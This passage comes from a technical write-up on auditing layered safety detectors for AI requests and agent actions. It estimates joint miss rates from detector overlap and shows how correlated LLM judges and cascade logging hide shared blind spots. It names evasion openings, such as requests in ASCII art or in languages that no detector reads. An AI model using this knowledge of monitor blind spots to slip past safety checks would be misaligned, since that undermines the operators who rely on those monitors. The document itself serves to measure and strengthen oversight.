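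total harmful items ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Suppose both detectors check the same million requests, and reviewers confirm that A caught 3,000 harmful ones, B caught 2,000, and 1,500 of these were the same requests. A therefore caught 75% of what B caught. If A does equally well on all harmful requests, its 3,000 catches are 75% of the total, so there were about 4,000 harmful requests. Together the detectors caught 3,500 different requests, so both missed about 500.

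Only confirmed catches belong in this calculation. If the operator used raw flags, harmless requests that both detectors flagged would count as shared catches. The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small, because a few more or fewer shared catches change it considerably.

The method assumes that an item A catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by B. This fails if some attacks are hard for every detector. Suppose the requests include another 2,000 harmful ones in a language that neither detector understands. The true total is then 6,000, and both detectors missed 2,500. But A still caught 3,000, B still caught 2,000, and they still shared 1,500, so the estimate remains 4,000:

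| | Estimate | True figures with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Caught by at least one detector | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Missed by both | 500 | 2,500 |
| Combined recall | 88% | 58% |

Nothing in the detectors' results can distinguish the two columns.

Specialised detectors cause the opposite error. If A catches 1,000 privacy violations, B catches 1,000 abusive messages and only 20 requests fall into both groups, the formula gives a total of 50,000. The overlap is small because the detectors detect different things, as Llama Guard and MD-Judge often did in the audit. Estimating each category separately reduces this problem if both detectors cover that category.

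With labelled data, it is possible to see how far off the estimate is. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a set of 174 pattern rules and four judge models on the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The labels mark 560 of the actions as ones to block. The last column below applies the two-detector formula to Yang's counts:

| Pair | Dangerous actions each missed | Actually missed by both | Estimated to be missed by both |
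|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 and 59 | 29 | 2 |

For the rules and a judge, the estimate is almost exactly right. For two judges from the same company, the estimate is only two shared misses, when there were 29. An operator using those two judges would conclude that together they had missed almost nothing.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

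A common argument for adding more layers rests on the same assumption. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three will miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, which is ten out of 10,000 attacks.

Now suppose that 500 of the attacks, or one in twenty, can't be detected by any of the three detectors. To have an overall miss rate of 10%, each detector must miss another 500 of the remaining 9,500. If those misses are independent, only about one of them will get past all three. The total is then about 501, or 5%, which is 50 times the first figure, even though each detector still has a miss rate of 10% when tested alone. A fourth detector that can't detect the same 500 attacks would hardly help, because it could stop only the one extra attack.

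Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0 and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The formula applies only when both detectors examine the same input.

The two Claude judges in Yang's study each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as theirs did with each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem on a task unrelated to safety. All nine judge models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when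 independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By the paper's measure, the nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

In Yang's study, the rules complemented a judge better. A detector's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how much it added to other checks. One extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The judges already blocked almost every action it newly caught.

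There are good reasons not to treat rules and judges as independent in general. Yang developed the rules and tuned them on part of the test data. On a held-out set about cloud services and software deployment, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions, so even a fully independent rule layer would have let through about half of the judge's misses. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most of the dangerous code, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped more. A statistical test also failed to establish independence. The study didn't include anyone trying to evade both layers at once, as a real attacker might. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the requests written in ASCII art (letters drawn with smaller characters), which suggests where such an attacker could start.

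### What a cascade removes from the log

These comparisons all require every detector's result on the same item, recorded under the same identifier. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a paper on factory inspection, lists the counts needed for the overlap method as the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. A cascade that stops at the first block can't provide these counts.

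Take the 4,000 harmful requests from the earlier example, without the shared blind spot, and run A before B:

| Results | If both detectors always run | If a block by A stops B |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged, B flagged | 1,500 | unknown |
| A flagged, B passed | 1,500 | unknown |
| A flagged, B skipped | 0 | 3,000 |
| A passed, B flagged | 500 | 500 |
| A passed, B passed | 500 | 500 |

The cascade blocks the same 3,500 requests with fewer checks, but the log no longer shows how often B would have agreed with A. If an analyst counts the skipped checks as passes, the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the analyst counts them as flags, the formula gives a total of 3,500, which would mean the two detectors together missed nothing. A log that merges duplicate findings, as DefenseClaw's pipeline does, can lose the overlap even when both detectors ran.

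An operator can estimate the overlap by running every detector on a random sample of requests. The application still blocks a request as soon as A flags it, and B can run afterwards without delaying the user. A 5% sample would contain about 200 of the 4,000 harmful requests. On average, A would catch 150 of these, B would catch 100, and 75 would be caught by both.

A runs on all traffic, so the operator already knows that it caught 3,000 harmful requests. In the sample, A caught 75 of the 100 harmful requests that B caught, which again gives an estimated total of 4,000. Because that 75% rate comes from only 100 cases, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 3,600 to 4,600. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for kinds of harmful requests that both guardrails miss.

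The application has to choose the sample before any detector runs, or the overlap won't represent ordinary traffic. Besides each detector's result, the rows for these requests need:

- a mark that the request belongs to the random share, and its chance of selection;
- a fingerprint of the text each detector read, because an earlier stage may have changed it;
- the model that answered, since in Yang's study another version of Claude Opus served 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of them only the recorded model name revealed it;
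- a separate value for requests that a detector sends to a person.

The last item can change a result a lot. One judge in Yang's study flagged 47 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. How to count them depends on whether a person is available to respond, so the log should record "review" as a separate value so the analyst can decide.

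Faulty identifiers distort the estimate too. Suppose both detectors run on everything, but 300 of their 1,500 shared catches have identifiers that don't match. The apparent overlap falls to 1,200, so the estimated total rises from 4,000 to 5,000, and the estimated number that both detectors missed rises from 500 to 1,200.

Even random sampling can't supply an output check's result for a prompt that the application blocked before the model replied. The operator could generate the reply in isolation and never show it to the user, but this requires another model call and may produce harmful text that someone then has to store safely.

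People still have to read a random sample of the unflagged requests to distinguish the two cases in the blind-spot example. A sample of 2,000 would contain about one harmful request if the detectors had missed 500, and about five if they had missed 2,500.
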